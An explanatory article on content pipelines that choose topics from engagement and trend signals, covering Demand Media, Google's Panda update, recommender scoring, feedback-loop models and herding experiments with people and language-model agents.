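# Automated content pipelines that choose topics from the engagement of other automated content

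## How a pipeline that follows engagement works

A content pipeline is software that chooses a topic, has a generative model produce text or video about it, and publishes the result with little or no human review. People usually run one to earn advertising money, so it needs topics that others will look at, and the easiest way to find them is to see what people are already looking at. Websites and platforms count reactions such as clicks, views, watch time, votes, comments, and shares. Each count is an engagement metric. A trend signal is any ranked list or score, built from engagement or search records, that shows what is popular now.

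A pipeline that chooses topics from a trend signal also affects that signal. Its articles collect clicks, the clicks help determine the next list of trending topics, and other pipelines use that list. If people wrote all the content and did all the clicking, this would be an automated version of what editors have always done with sales figures. But when much of the popular material is machine-made content (text, images, audio or video produced mostly by a generative model) and some of the clicks are machine engagement, which comes from software, a pipeline may be choosing its topics from the success of other pipelines. Researchers have studied the parts of this loop far more than the whole. How often it occurs, and how it affects public discussion and the text that later models learn from, are much harder to establish than the mechanism.

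### One cycle

A full cycle has seven steps.

1. The software reads a trend signal and extracts candidate topics.
2. It scores each topic by expected income: roughly, the views an article should draw times the advertising income per view, less the cost of making the article.
3. It puts the best topic into a prompt and sends the prompt to a model.
4. It adds a headline and an image.
5. It publishes.
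6. Some hours or days later it reads the results in views, shares and money.
7. It adjusts, giving more weight to the topics and formats that paid.

Anyone with a WordPress blog can install most of this with a free plugin, Sprout Sage Solutions' *Trendly AI Post*. WordPress is a widely used program for running websites. The plugin fetches current stories for a chosen region from Google News and sends a topic to the owner's choice of model (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude). It puts the topic in a template for a news, how-to, list or opinion article, and the owner can add three paragraphs of old writing for the model to imitate. The model returns an article with a title, subheadings and a set of questions and answers. The plugin then adds a stock photograph or a generated picture, links the post to earlier ones on the same site, adds hidden labels that help search engines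 display the page, and has the model draft captions for social networks. On its automatic schedule, it does this once or twice a day. The owner can hold the drafts for review, as the developers recommend, or have them published automatically.

The plugin lacks the second step and the last two. Its description mentions no way to estimate income, and its analytics page counts the posts it has generated, the models that wrote them and the most common source topics, but not readers. An owner who wants a closed loop has to look up the site's traffic and advertising revenue and change the settings by hand, or add more software.

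In its public account of how its news products work, Google says it identifies top stories "based primarily on what publishers are writing about". If the feed that the plugin reads works the same way, a blog running the plugin mainly follows what other publishers cover, and reflects what readers click only indirectly. The plugin avoids covering the same story twice on one blog, but it has no such check across blogs, and a thousand owners with the same region setting would draw on much the same list on the same morning.

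### The version with human writers

Choosing topics this way is older than language models. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) names two early companies, About.com and Weblogs Inc., that built articles around popular search terms. Demand Media, founded in California in 2006, later made the practice notorious. Critics called it a content farm, meaning an operation that publishes large volumes of cheap content to earn advertising or referral income. Demand Media started with an estimate of what each piece would earn, according to Poynter (2009), while most publishers made something and hoped it would earn money.

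In a 2009 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, the *Wired* journalist Daniel Roth described how the system produced one article. An algorithm identified "cake" and "butterfly" as words that people were searching for, that advertisers paid well to appear beside, and that rarely appeared together in existing content. A second algorithm looked for longer searches containing both words. Proofreaders, paid eight cents a headline, turned the resulting string of words into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelance writer claimed the title and wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor edited it for $2.50. Roth said the company was making about 4,000 items a day this way, and that the algorithm's titles were worth five times as much as those its editors had thought up. He did not give a source for the second figure on air.

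The income scoring was quite formal. In Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to American regulators, the company explained that it made content whose predicted return exceeded a minimum threshold, and that it based its forecasts on the results of earlier batches, typically everything it had published in a given quarter. For each batch it calculated an internal rate of return: the annual rate *r* at which

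C = Σ Rₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where C is what the batch cost to make and Rₜ is the advertising revenue it brought in at time *t*, less certain running costs. Money that arrives early raises *r* more than the same money arriving late. So Demand Media closed the loop that the blogging plugin leaves open, and it did so with people at every keyboard.

Demand Media was also an early example of what such a loop tends to produce. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* found three articles about applying for a credit card online listed on one page of eHow, the company's largest site. Two of them had the same title. A reader needs only one such article, but "apply for credit card online" and "apply online for credit cards" are different searches, so a system that values each search phrase separately may produce an article for each.

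### What generative models changed

The butterfly article cost about $17.70 in fees. If a page earns half a cent per view (a rate invented for illustration), that article needs about 3,500 views to recover its cost, while one that costs two cents to generate needs four. A pipeline of this kind publishes whatever clears its threshold, so a lower cost widens the margin on the old topics and also adds a very large number of topics that nobody would previously have paid a person to write about.

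News is probably the most important of these. Demand Media preferred long-lived subjects because, as it told its investors, articles about events go stale too soon to earn back their cost. Roth similarly wrote that advertisers in 2009 would not pay to appear next to breaking stories. When an article takes minutes to produce and costs almost nothing, a day's traffic can cover its cost, which helps explain why a plugin built on language models starts from the headlines.

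Human writers could also turn down a title. Demand Media's freelancers chose titles from a list, and the company warned investors that in the vast majority of cases no agreement required them to write anything beyond the piece they had just picked. It attributed its supply of writers partly to newspaper layoffs. If nobody claimed a title, the article was not written. Finished articles went through copy editing, fact checking and an automated plagiarism check, however hurried. A model may decline a request that breaks its provider's rules, but it will not turn down a title because the fee is too low or because the site already has two similar articles.

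### What Google did to Demand Media

The business's large weakness was its dependence on Google. In 2011 Google supplied a third of Demand Media's revenue, through advertising and content deals, and Google searches brought eHow 54% of its page views. In February of that year Google announced a ranking change, later nicknamed Panda, in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). It lowered the position of sites that copied others or offered readers little, and noticeably altered the results of 11.8% of American queries.

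Google's algorithm update at first missed eHow, the most famous content farm. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, reported figures from the search-analytics firm Sistrix showing that competitors such as Mahalo had suffered but eHow had not. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users and began, in some cases, to use data on which sites people had blocked. This second round noticeably affected only about 2% of American queries, but Demand Media, eHow's owner, dated the site's decline from that quarter.

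Visitors fell from 75.5 million in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July, and Demand Media's share price dropped from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. The company halved its spending on cheap how-to articles, removed thousands of redundant ones and required its writers to know their subjects. The audience partly came back, then shrank again. The Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that eHow had 46.3 million American visitors in September 2013, down from 70.5 million in March 2011. Not all of that decline can be blamed on Google, since by then the company had changed what it made.

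Demand Media also responded by looking for a different signal. Its chief executive told the newspaper that the company had built itself around what people typed into search engines and was now adapting to mobile, social and video. In practice, that meant producing more of what people share on Facebook, including humour. The company was coming to rely on Facebook, rather than search engines, to reach readers.

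### How a recommender learns

On a social platform, software called a recommender system selects the items each user sees. It is much less constrained than a search engine, whose results have to answer a query. Amplification is the extra exposure a recommender gives an item compared with a stated baseline, such as a feed in time order.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how a recommendation system ranks posts. The system estimates how likely a user is to engage with each available post and sorts the user's feed by that estimate. It bases the estimate on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past. Users are similar if they have engaged with the same posts, and posts are similar if the same users have engaged with them. A new post has no such history, so the system relies at first on its content,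 then increasingly on behaviour as reactions arrive. The system learns from every post it displays, including those that users scroll past.

Platforms want revenue and users who return, but no one can trace a single post's effect on either, so they use engagement, which they can measure. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, engagement is also a sign of attention, which platforms can sell to advertisers. But engagement is a poor measure of what users would choose on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets the engagement-based ranking selected for them.

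X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to serve as an example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe four stages: the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, scores them, filters out those that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the remainder with advertisements. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the scoring rule, which is a weighted sum:

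S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k*, and wₖ is the weight X gives that action. In the version X released in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights, in which a reply counted 5.0.

Such a revision affects anyone who makes content to fit the score. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.2% of a reply, while post B, which starts arguments, has 2%, 0.5% and 1%. Under the 2023 weights, B scores higher, at 0.150 to A's 0.097. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0 and the other two stay the same, A leads by 0.080 to 0.065. A pipeline that had come to favour argumentative posts would then lose reach and drift towards posts that get more likes, even if its operator had never read the rule.

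Reach is also very uneven. In a study cited in the first of the Knight essays, the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76% of its views, and the most viewed video had on average 64 times the views of the median one. In an attempt to predict retweets, also cited there, knowing the content of a tweet hardly improved on knowing who had sent it. If success depends that much on chance, it makes sense to publish many posts, which generative models have made easier, and a pipeline that copies last week's hit is copying something that succeeded partly by luck.

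### Who made it, and who clicked

X's weighted sum doesn't account for whether a person or a machine made a post, or whether the accounts that liked it are automated. The filters around the sum may well do so, as X has a spam filter that uses its own language model, Grok. But Bekavac and Mayer found that the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, so outsiders cannot tell how much X penalizes a post for being machine-made.

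| | People supplied the engagement | Machines supplied the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **People made the content** | Readers open a reporter's story. Its popularity reflects public interest. | Bots play a musician's song. Its popularity reflects the effort of whoever runs the bots. |
| **Machines made the content** | Readers open a generated article. The interest is real, though perhaps nobody checked the article. | Bots play a generated video. No person need have made it or watched it. |

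A pipeline that imitates the generated article in the lower left at least serves an audience, but one that imitates either case on the right may be responding to demand that doesn't exist. A single view count can include both human and automated views, and a list of trending topics can draw on all four cells.

Trend signals seldom record which cell of the table an item belongs to, though some partly separate the cells. Google Trends, which charts interest in search terms, takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. Google states that it filters out repeated searches by the same person, searches made by its own AI products, and the vast majority of irregular activity. Automated searches can still get through in rare cases, and Google sometimes leaves them in on purpose so that the senders don't learn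 they have been detected. This filtering is a serious attempt to separate human from automated engagement (the table's columns), but it doesn't separate human-made from generated content (the rows). If a generated video about an actor makes many people curious, real people search for the actor's name, and the chart rises just as it would after a newspaper interview.

So an operator who asks for popular topics can end up with a pipeline that follows machine-made content, without anyone having intended it. If the signal is based on what publishers are covering, this could in principle happen without any clicks, because enough automated sites writing about a story could make it look bigger. Such sites may not carry any weight in Google's selection, however. Google says its algorithms favour authoritative sources, and its policies exclude sites that misrepresent their ownership or purpose.

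### Three loops at three speeds

Each cycle of the publishing loop described so far takes hours. The WordPress plugin keeps its list of trending topics for 15 minutes before fetching a new one.

The ranking loop runs around it. A recommender or search engine learns from the reactions to what pipelines have published and changes what it promotes. As a rule of thumb, this takes days to weeks, but parts of the loop can move much faster. *Monolith* (2022) describes a recommender from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trains continuously on user actions and regularly sends updated parameters to the servers that build people's feeds. Such a system can respond to a new kind of post before the pipeline that made it has made another. Companies change the aims of their ranking far more slowly. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012 and switched to expected watch time only after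 misleading thumbnails had become widespread. Google had worked on its 2011 change for months.

The training loop is the slowest, with each turn taking months. Developers collect text from the web, some of it written by pipelines, and train new models on it. Pipelines then use those models to write. Repeated turns risk model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and quality then declines. In six months, a single blog on the plugin's faster setting publishes about 360 posts. If its owner then quits and deletes them all, the publishing loop stops that day, but any copies already collected for training remain.

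## What mathematical models and simulations predict

No one can run a controlled experiment on the whole web, so much of the theory about content pipelines comes from mathematics and simulation. Some published models predict that attention will concentrate on a few topics, while others predict that producers will spread out to avoid one another. Each model covers part of the loop, such as a recommender learning from clicks or creators competing for exposure. None includes pipelines that choose topics from a trend signal that other pipelines helped to produce, but a single equation can show how such a system could behave.

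### One topic's share of the signal

The equation is an illustration, and its values are invented. Suppose a trend signal covers two topics, A and B, and A's share of it is x. In the next round A's share becomes

x′ = (1 − m)h + m · xᵍ / (xᵍ + (1 − x)ᵍ)

Here h is the share that human demand alone would give A, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight the signal gives to pipeline-made articles. The exponent g measures how strongly pipelines favour the leading topic. At g = 1, they publish on each topic in proportion to its current share. At g = 2, a topic with twice its rival's share gets four times as many articles.

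When copying is proportional (g = 1), the equation reduces to x′ = (1 − m)h + mx, and the share always returns to h, though pipelines delay the return. If a celebrity's wedding pushes A's share above h, the excess shrinks each round to m times its previous size. Half of it is gone after one round at m = 0.5, but only after about 6.6 rounds at m = 0.9.

With g = 2, a fad can become permanent. Suppose readers like the two topics equally (h = 0.5). Near an even split, each round multiplies a small lead by m × g, so the lead grows whenever m exceeds 1/g, or 0.5 here. At m = 0.8, a topic that starts at 55% moves to 58, 62, 69, 76, 83 and then 87%, and settles near 88.7%. With the same reader preferences, a topic that starts at 45% settles near 11.3%.

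The topic people want less can still end up with the larger share. If human demand would give A only 40%, with m and g unchanged, A still settles near 86% once something lifts its share above roughly 53%. A burst of fake clicks would be enough, and the buyer could stop paying as soon as A passed that threshold. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) makes the same point about real recommenders, which make it worthwhile to hire click farms and bots because they promote whatever gets engagement early.

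In the equation, h stays constant whatever people see, and publishing more on a topic gives that topic more of the signal. Research on recommenders gives reason to doubt the first assumption, and research on competition gives reason to doubt that more articles bring more attention.

### Recommenders that learn from their own choices

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled a single user whose interests change in response to recommendations. The user has an interest score for each item, and is more likely to click on items with higher scores. A click moves the score by a fixed amount, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the other direction. The researchers call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They proved that this happens to any item the system keeps showing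 for ever, under mild conditions. Roughly, it is enough that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further.

The paper then simulates five recommenders, each showing a user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Four of them quickly narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the five items that repetition reinforced most. The fifth picked items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but slowly.

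The best remedies for narrowing in the simulation were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items. The items in this model are independent of one another and can stand for whole categories, so a larger supply of machine-made articles does not necessarily protect against narrowing if, for example, a thousand of them cover the same actor and add no new category.

Users' choices can become more alike even when their tastes stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user chose one item per round, influenced by its position in a ranked list. The researchers measured how much pairs of users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations that matched everyone's true preferences. When they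 trained the recommender once, the extra overlap was slight and soon disappeared. When they retrained it every round on choices that its earlier lists had influenced, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal, with no corresponding benefit to users. The users whose choices had become most like their neighbours' tended to lose the most.

Of the recommenders that Chaney and colleagues tested, the one most like a trending page ranks items by total past interactions and shows everyone the same list. It made users' choices most alike across the whole population. This is homogenisation of choices, whereas the term more often refers to a fall in the variety of the content itself, measured across items. In this simulation, ten new items arrived each round whatever users had picked, so the content did not respond to their choices.

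Later simulations use real purchase and listening records, and they help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether recommenders narrow or widen what people consume. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from the histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's list instead of choosing alone. When the ends of different runs were compared, a higher adoption rate could seem to give individuals more variety. But within any one run, with the adoption rate held constant, each person's variety fell over time under every recommender tested. Purchases and listening across the whole population often became more concentrated on popular items too.

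Some of that decline may come from the simulated users rather than the recommender. When these users choose without the recommender, 40% of their options are the most popular items overall and another 40% are items they have often chosen before, so they would still tend towards popular and familiar items.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced simple simulated users with language-model agents, 5,000 shopping for office products and 20,000 for toys. The simulation ran for 15 cycles of recommendation, choice and retraining. Two newer recommenders, which generate a code for the next item instead of scoring each item separately, generally kept feeds more varied than two older ones. Even so, the generated codes could become more concentrated over the cycles. This effect was stronger when the codes reflected which items the same people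 buy than when they reflected what the items are. Larger recommenders kept more variety.

The agents in that study have to pick something from every list, but real people can close the app. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) modeled how this could affect people's opinions. In their model, each click changes a person's opinion to a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended one. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, a person who starts at −1 and always clicks on recommendations of +1 ends up at +0.25, having switched sides on the issue. If the person gradually stops clicking, their opinion returns to −1, because the model includes outside influences that pull people back to where they started.

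This assumption plays the same role as the human-demand term, h, in the share equation. That term ties topic choice to independent human demand only if people's interests recover once they look away. Otherwise, a pipeline that has dominated the signal for long enough will have changed the demand it is meant to follow.

### Creators who respond to the ranking

Game-theoretic models include the people or programs that make the content, which these simulations leave out. Each creator chooses what to make, knowing how the recommender works, and researchers look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can do better by changing only its own content.

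Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, represent users and items as lists of numbers whose product measures how well they match. A temperature setting determines how exposure depends on the match. At low temperatures the best match gets nearly all the exposure, and creators specialise. At high temperatures, as when a platform adds randomness to try out different items, a perfect match gets only slightly more exposure than a fair one. Creators then do better by being a fair match for everybody, so the situation in which they all aim at the average user is close to an equilibrium.

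This complicates the advice from Jiang and colleagues, because random exploration keeps a feed varied when the set of items is fixed, but may make the items themselves blander if creators adapt to it. The result depends on creators knowing everything relevant and choosing perfectly, and on users and the recommender never changing. Human creators rarely know or choose that well, but a pipeline that publishes thousands of variants and keeps what works might come closer.

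Production costs also affect whether creators specialise. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who choose both a genre and a level of quality, with cost proportional to the size of the content vector raised to the power β. If two users have entirely separate tastes, an item that serves both as well as a specialised item serves one is, by Pythagoras, √2 times as large, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much. It also wins twice as many users. The two factors are equal at β = 2, which is the threshold the paper finds. At or below it, creators can all settle on one general-purpose genre, and above it they specialise.

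In this model, the number of creators doesn't affect whether they specialise. Generative models have changed the cost of content, but their effect on β is unclear. If an article that suits everyone now costs hardly more than one that suits a few, creators in the model would tend to produce the general article. The model also assumes that each creator publishes only one item, whereas a pipeline can publish both kinds.

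*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement through quality or clickbait, where clickbait takes less effort. Clickbait is limited because readers dislike it and leave if an item's benefit to them is below zero. Suppose that benefit is quality, minus half the amount of clickbait, plus 1. An item with 4 units of clickbait then needs 1 unit of quality to keep the reader, and one with 6 units needs 2. Creators add quality to make up for the clickbait, so at equilibrium the two rise together.

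The researchers show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators make different content under each rule. They also looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using favourites as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets got more favourites, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Favourites are also a questionable measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement.

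Machine engagement would upset this balance because bots don't leave when an article is poor. If the risk of losing readers is the only incentive to supply quality, that incentive disappears when a pipeline's clicks come from software.

Creators' content may also grow more alike within separate clusters without converging on a single position. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models creators who move towards the opinions of the users they reach. These creators formed clusters when the recommender gave each user the best-matching content.

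*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) finds that an advertising-funded platform does best by showing viewers some content they would rather not see, because exposure motivates the creators of that content to keep producing. An automated pipeline needs only to cover its tiny costs to keep producing, so a platform that could identify pipelines would have less reason to give them this extra exposure.

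### Human creators against a generator

Yao and colleagues (2024) modelled a contest for attention between human creators and a generative system that learns from their work. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) extends the model by letting creators decide how much of their content to share with the system. Each contestant receives attention in proportion to the quality of its content, and the quality of the system's content is α times the total quality of what creators have shared.

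If everyone shares everything, the generator's portion of the attention is α/(1 + α), or half when α = 1. Better human work doesn't change this portion, because it improves the generator too. Creators can avoid this by withholding their content, but the platform can offer them part of the generator's revenue to share it. A creator gains by sharing when the fraction offered exceeds the creator's share of the total quality on the platform. With ten equal creators and nobody sharing, any offer above 10% is enough. Once one creator accepts, the generator improves, everyone else's share falls, and the same offer becomes more attractive to them. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

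Dependence on people strongly limits the generator in this contest. The generator learns only from people, produces nothing of value if nobody shares, and cannot attract visitors to the platform by itself. Pipelines that copy one another's hits have no such limit, at least until their output begins to affect the training of later models.

### Why competition might spread producers out

The strongest reason to expect variety is that each article gets fewer clicks when more articles cover the same topic. Suppose readers will give 900 clicks to articles about A and 300 to articles about B, however many there are, and that articles on the same topic share its clicks equally. If twelve pipelines publish one article each and all choose A, each gets 75 clicks, while the first to switch to B would get 300. Pipelines keep switching until nine articles cover A and three cover B, and each gets 100 clicks.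 No pipeline then gains by switching, because a tenth article on A would get only 90 clicks and a fourth on B only 75.

Raghavan (2024) proves in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that this reasoning holds quite generally, even when every producer uses the same generative tool. If C producers choose a topic of value d, each earns d/C^γ, where γ measures how much crowding hurts. Adding producers or increasing γ never makes the equilibrium less diverse. When very many producers divide the clicks equally (γ = 1), output becomes proportional to demand, as in the example with nine articles and three.

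Competition still produces less variety than would be best for everyone. With two producers and topics worth 3 and 2, each picks the more valuable topic 80% of the time at equilibrium, although 60% would serve demand better. A producer who joins a crowded topic takes clicks from the others and has no reason to consider their loss. Raghavan proves that welfare is always at least half of what it could be.

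Raghavan tested the theory with the word game Scattergories, in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and score best if no one else gives the same answer. Six small language models supplied the answers. Llama 3.1 did best when playing alone, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. With more players, Phi 3.5 did better because it had a wider range of correct answers. In a second test, competition among users of four image generators led them to spread across the generators and produce more varied app icons. In both tests, Raghavan calculated which choices would be stable. No real publishers took part, and there is no evidence that they would reach the same result.

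A pipeline that ranks topics by total views ignores how many articles share those views. If topic A draws 900 clicks and topic B draws 300, it picks A whether A has one article or fifty, because the total doesn't fall as more articles divide it. Twelve such pipelines would all write about A and get 75 clicks each, although one that wrote about B instead would get 300. To choose B, a pipeline would have to divide views by the number of competing articles, or at least compare how many views its own articles get on each topic.

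Always picking the top topic does more harm here than using total views. If the twelve pipelines divided their articles in proportion to total views, as in the share equation with g = 1, they would write nine articles on A and three on B, even without any information about crowding. With g = 2, they would write about eleven on A and one on B.

### What decides between the two predictions

To notice that a topic has become crowded, an operator has to measure returns and also recognise which articles compete with each other. An owner who relies on the WordPress plugin's count of posts would miss the crowding. Demand Media calculated returns but still ended up with near-identical credit-card guides.

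Even operators who do both can go wrong if they all react at once. Suppose all twelve pipelines are writing about A when their software detects that B is empty. If they all switch the same morning, each gets 25 clicks and A is left empty, so the next day they all switch back. Raghavan's game settles down when producers adjust one at a time, but pipelines that read the same list on the same schedule may keep switching.

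The most important assumption is probably that demand is fixed. In the crowding example, a new article about A only takes clicks from the others. But if a recommender treats a wave of articles as a sign of interest and shows the topic to more people, or if bots click on whatever is new, the new article also adds clicks. In Raghavan's formula this corresponds to γ below 1, and with many producers each topic's share of output becomes proportional to d^(1/γ). At γ = 0.5, topics worth 900 and 300 attract articles in the ratio 9 to 1, as they would from pipelines with g = 2. The ratio then stays at 9 to 1 because d never changes in his model, whereas the share equation uses each round's result as the next round's input, so the lead can keep growing.

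Cheap production increases the number of articles without changing the balance of topics. At the rates used earlier for illustration, half a cent per view and two cents per article, new articles remain profitable until there are 225 on A and 75 on B, each getting four clicks. That is 25 times as many articles as before, but the ratio is still three to one, so competition has preserved the variety of topics, as the theory predicts. It has not made the 225 articles on A differ from one another. Raghavan found that changing the prompt altered a language model's ranking of possible answers much less than changing the model did, so if most of those articles come from the same two or three models, readers may find a good range of subjects but very little variety within each.

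## What controlled experiments show about following engagement

In the models just described, a small lead fades or takes over depending on how strongly choosers follow what is already popular. View counts on a live website cannot show how strongly people follow popularity, because an article with many views may simply be good. Experimenters therefore set the popularity signal themselves, or run the same market several times and compare the winners. Their subjects include teenagers choosing songs, people voting on comments, users of Twitter and X, and language models. Each experiment tests only one part of the loop.

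### Songs with and without a download count

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors on a website called Music Lab. Most of the visitors came from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it if they wished. A fifth of them, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

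The experiment ran twice. In the first run, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a trending page.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one song has the entire market. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all songs. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another differs by 6 percentage points for that pair. In both runs, visible download counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and both effects were larger with the ordered list.

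Quality still affected how well a song did. The researchers measured quality by a song's share among visitors who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Two pipelines that read the charts of different worlds could have copied different hits, even though the audiences had the same tastes.

The ordered list is harder to interpret than the grid, because it changes a song's position as well as showing its popularity, and people tend to start at the top of a list. The two runs also drew different participants. Women made up 36% of the first and 74% of the second, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues. A later run with 2,930 people who differed in background and musical preferences gave similar results, so the mix of participants probably matters little. The median visitor listened to one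 song and downloaded none, so a keen minority produced most of the counts. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it, but they could not test this in the experiment.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. The popularity count affected whether people listened to a song but made no material difference to whether they downloaded it after hearing it.

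Clicks are among the easiest reactions to count, but a trend signal built on them picks up herding, because a click records the first step, where the herding happens. Downloads per listen would have been a better guide to what people liked, much as views per competing article are a better guide for a pipeline than total views.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts gave visitors false information about which songs were popular. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity and reduced total downloads. An operator who buys fake popularity may therefore both distort the market and shrink it.

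### One extra vote

In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a working news-discussion site resembling Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one artificial up-vote, one artificial down-vote or no artificial vote. According to MIT News, an artificial up-vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to rate it favourably. It also raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average.

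Fake down-votes on a comment attracted further down-votes but even more up-votes, apparently from readers who thought the comment had been treated unfairly. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the net effect was slightly above zero and not statistically significant.

Up-votes led to more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked at the time whether subjectivity or emotion explained the pattern, but the experiment could not show whether either did.

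Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the journal's reviewers pressed the team on whether the fake vote had attracted different voters without changing anyone's opinion. The same users voted on many comments, so the team could compare similar voters. They found little sign that the fake vote attracted different kinds of people, and some evidence that the same kinds of people voted up more often.

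This result could be somewhat encouraging to sellers of machine engagement, since one early vote costs almost nothing. But a 25% lift is far short of the takeover in the share equation. The experiment also measured only how readers respond to a score, whereas in a pipeline the score also changes what gets written next.

*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) tested whether people choose differently when they know that the other players are bots. In the experiment, 1,997 people played 11 rounds of a game against 20 scripted bots. Players chose between two options, and the less popular one paid more, much as a less crowded topic earns a pipeline more. The researchers told half of the participants that their opponents were bots. This changed what people believed about the other players, but it shifted their choices by only about one percentage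 point. When 90% of the bots were choosing one option, which made it the worse choice, 52% of people still chose it.

The researchers classed 30% of participants as irrational herders, but that figure deserves little weight. It counts anyone who chose an option more often after most bots began choosing it. Under that definition, someone who chose by coin toss for five rounds before the bots' change and five rounds after would count as a herder 38% of the time. The game's rules were also deliberately hard to work out. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because both faced the same rules.

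### Language models as the crowd

A model asked to pick a topic from a list of trending ones is in the same position as a Music Lab visitor. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with 168,480 agents built on 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, to reduce the risk that the songs were in a model's training data, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics.

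Each agent received an invented listener's age, gender, country and favourite genres. It chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. As in the original, there were three arrangements: no counts, counts beside titles in random order, and counts in a list with the most recommended song at the top.

To measure how far a crowd strayed from independent judgement, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

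D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in a world with counts and qᵢ is its share in the world without them. D is 0 when the two match, and it grows faster than the shift itself. If two songs would split the market evenly without counts, a 70–30 result gives 0.08 and a 90–10 result gives 0.37.

By this measure, the models on average strayed about nine times as far as people did when the titles were in random order, and four times as far when the list was ordered. The models varied widely. With the ordered list, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, strayed more than eight times as far as people did. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in an ordered-list world, about 4% of the total, predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

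People also recovered from early mistakes, while models mostly did not. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can happen when many people follow the crowd but enough choose what they think is best to encourage others to do the same. In the original Music Lab data, the correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half of the run to 0.77 in the second with random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ordered list. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among the language models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change with the ordered list was close to zero.

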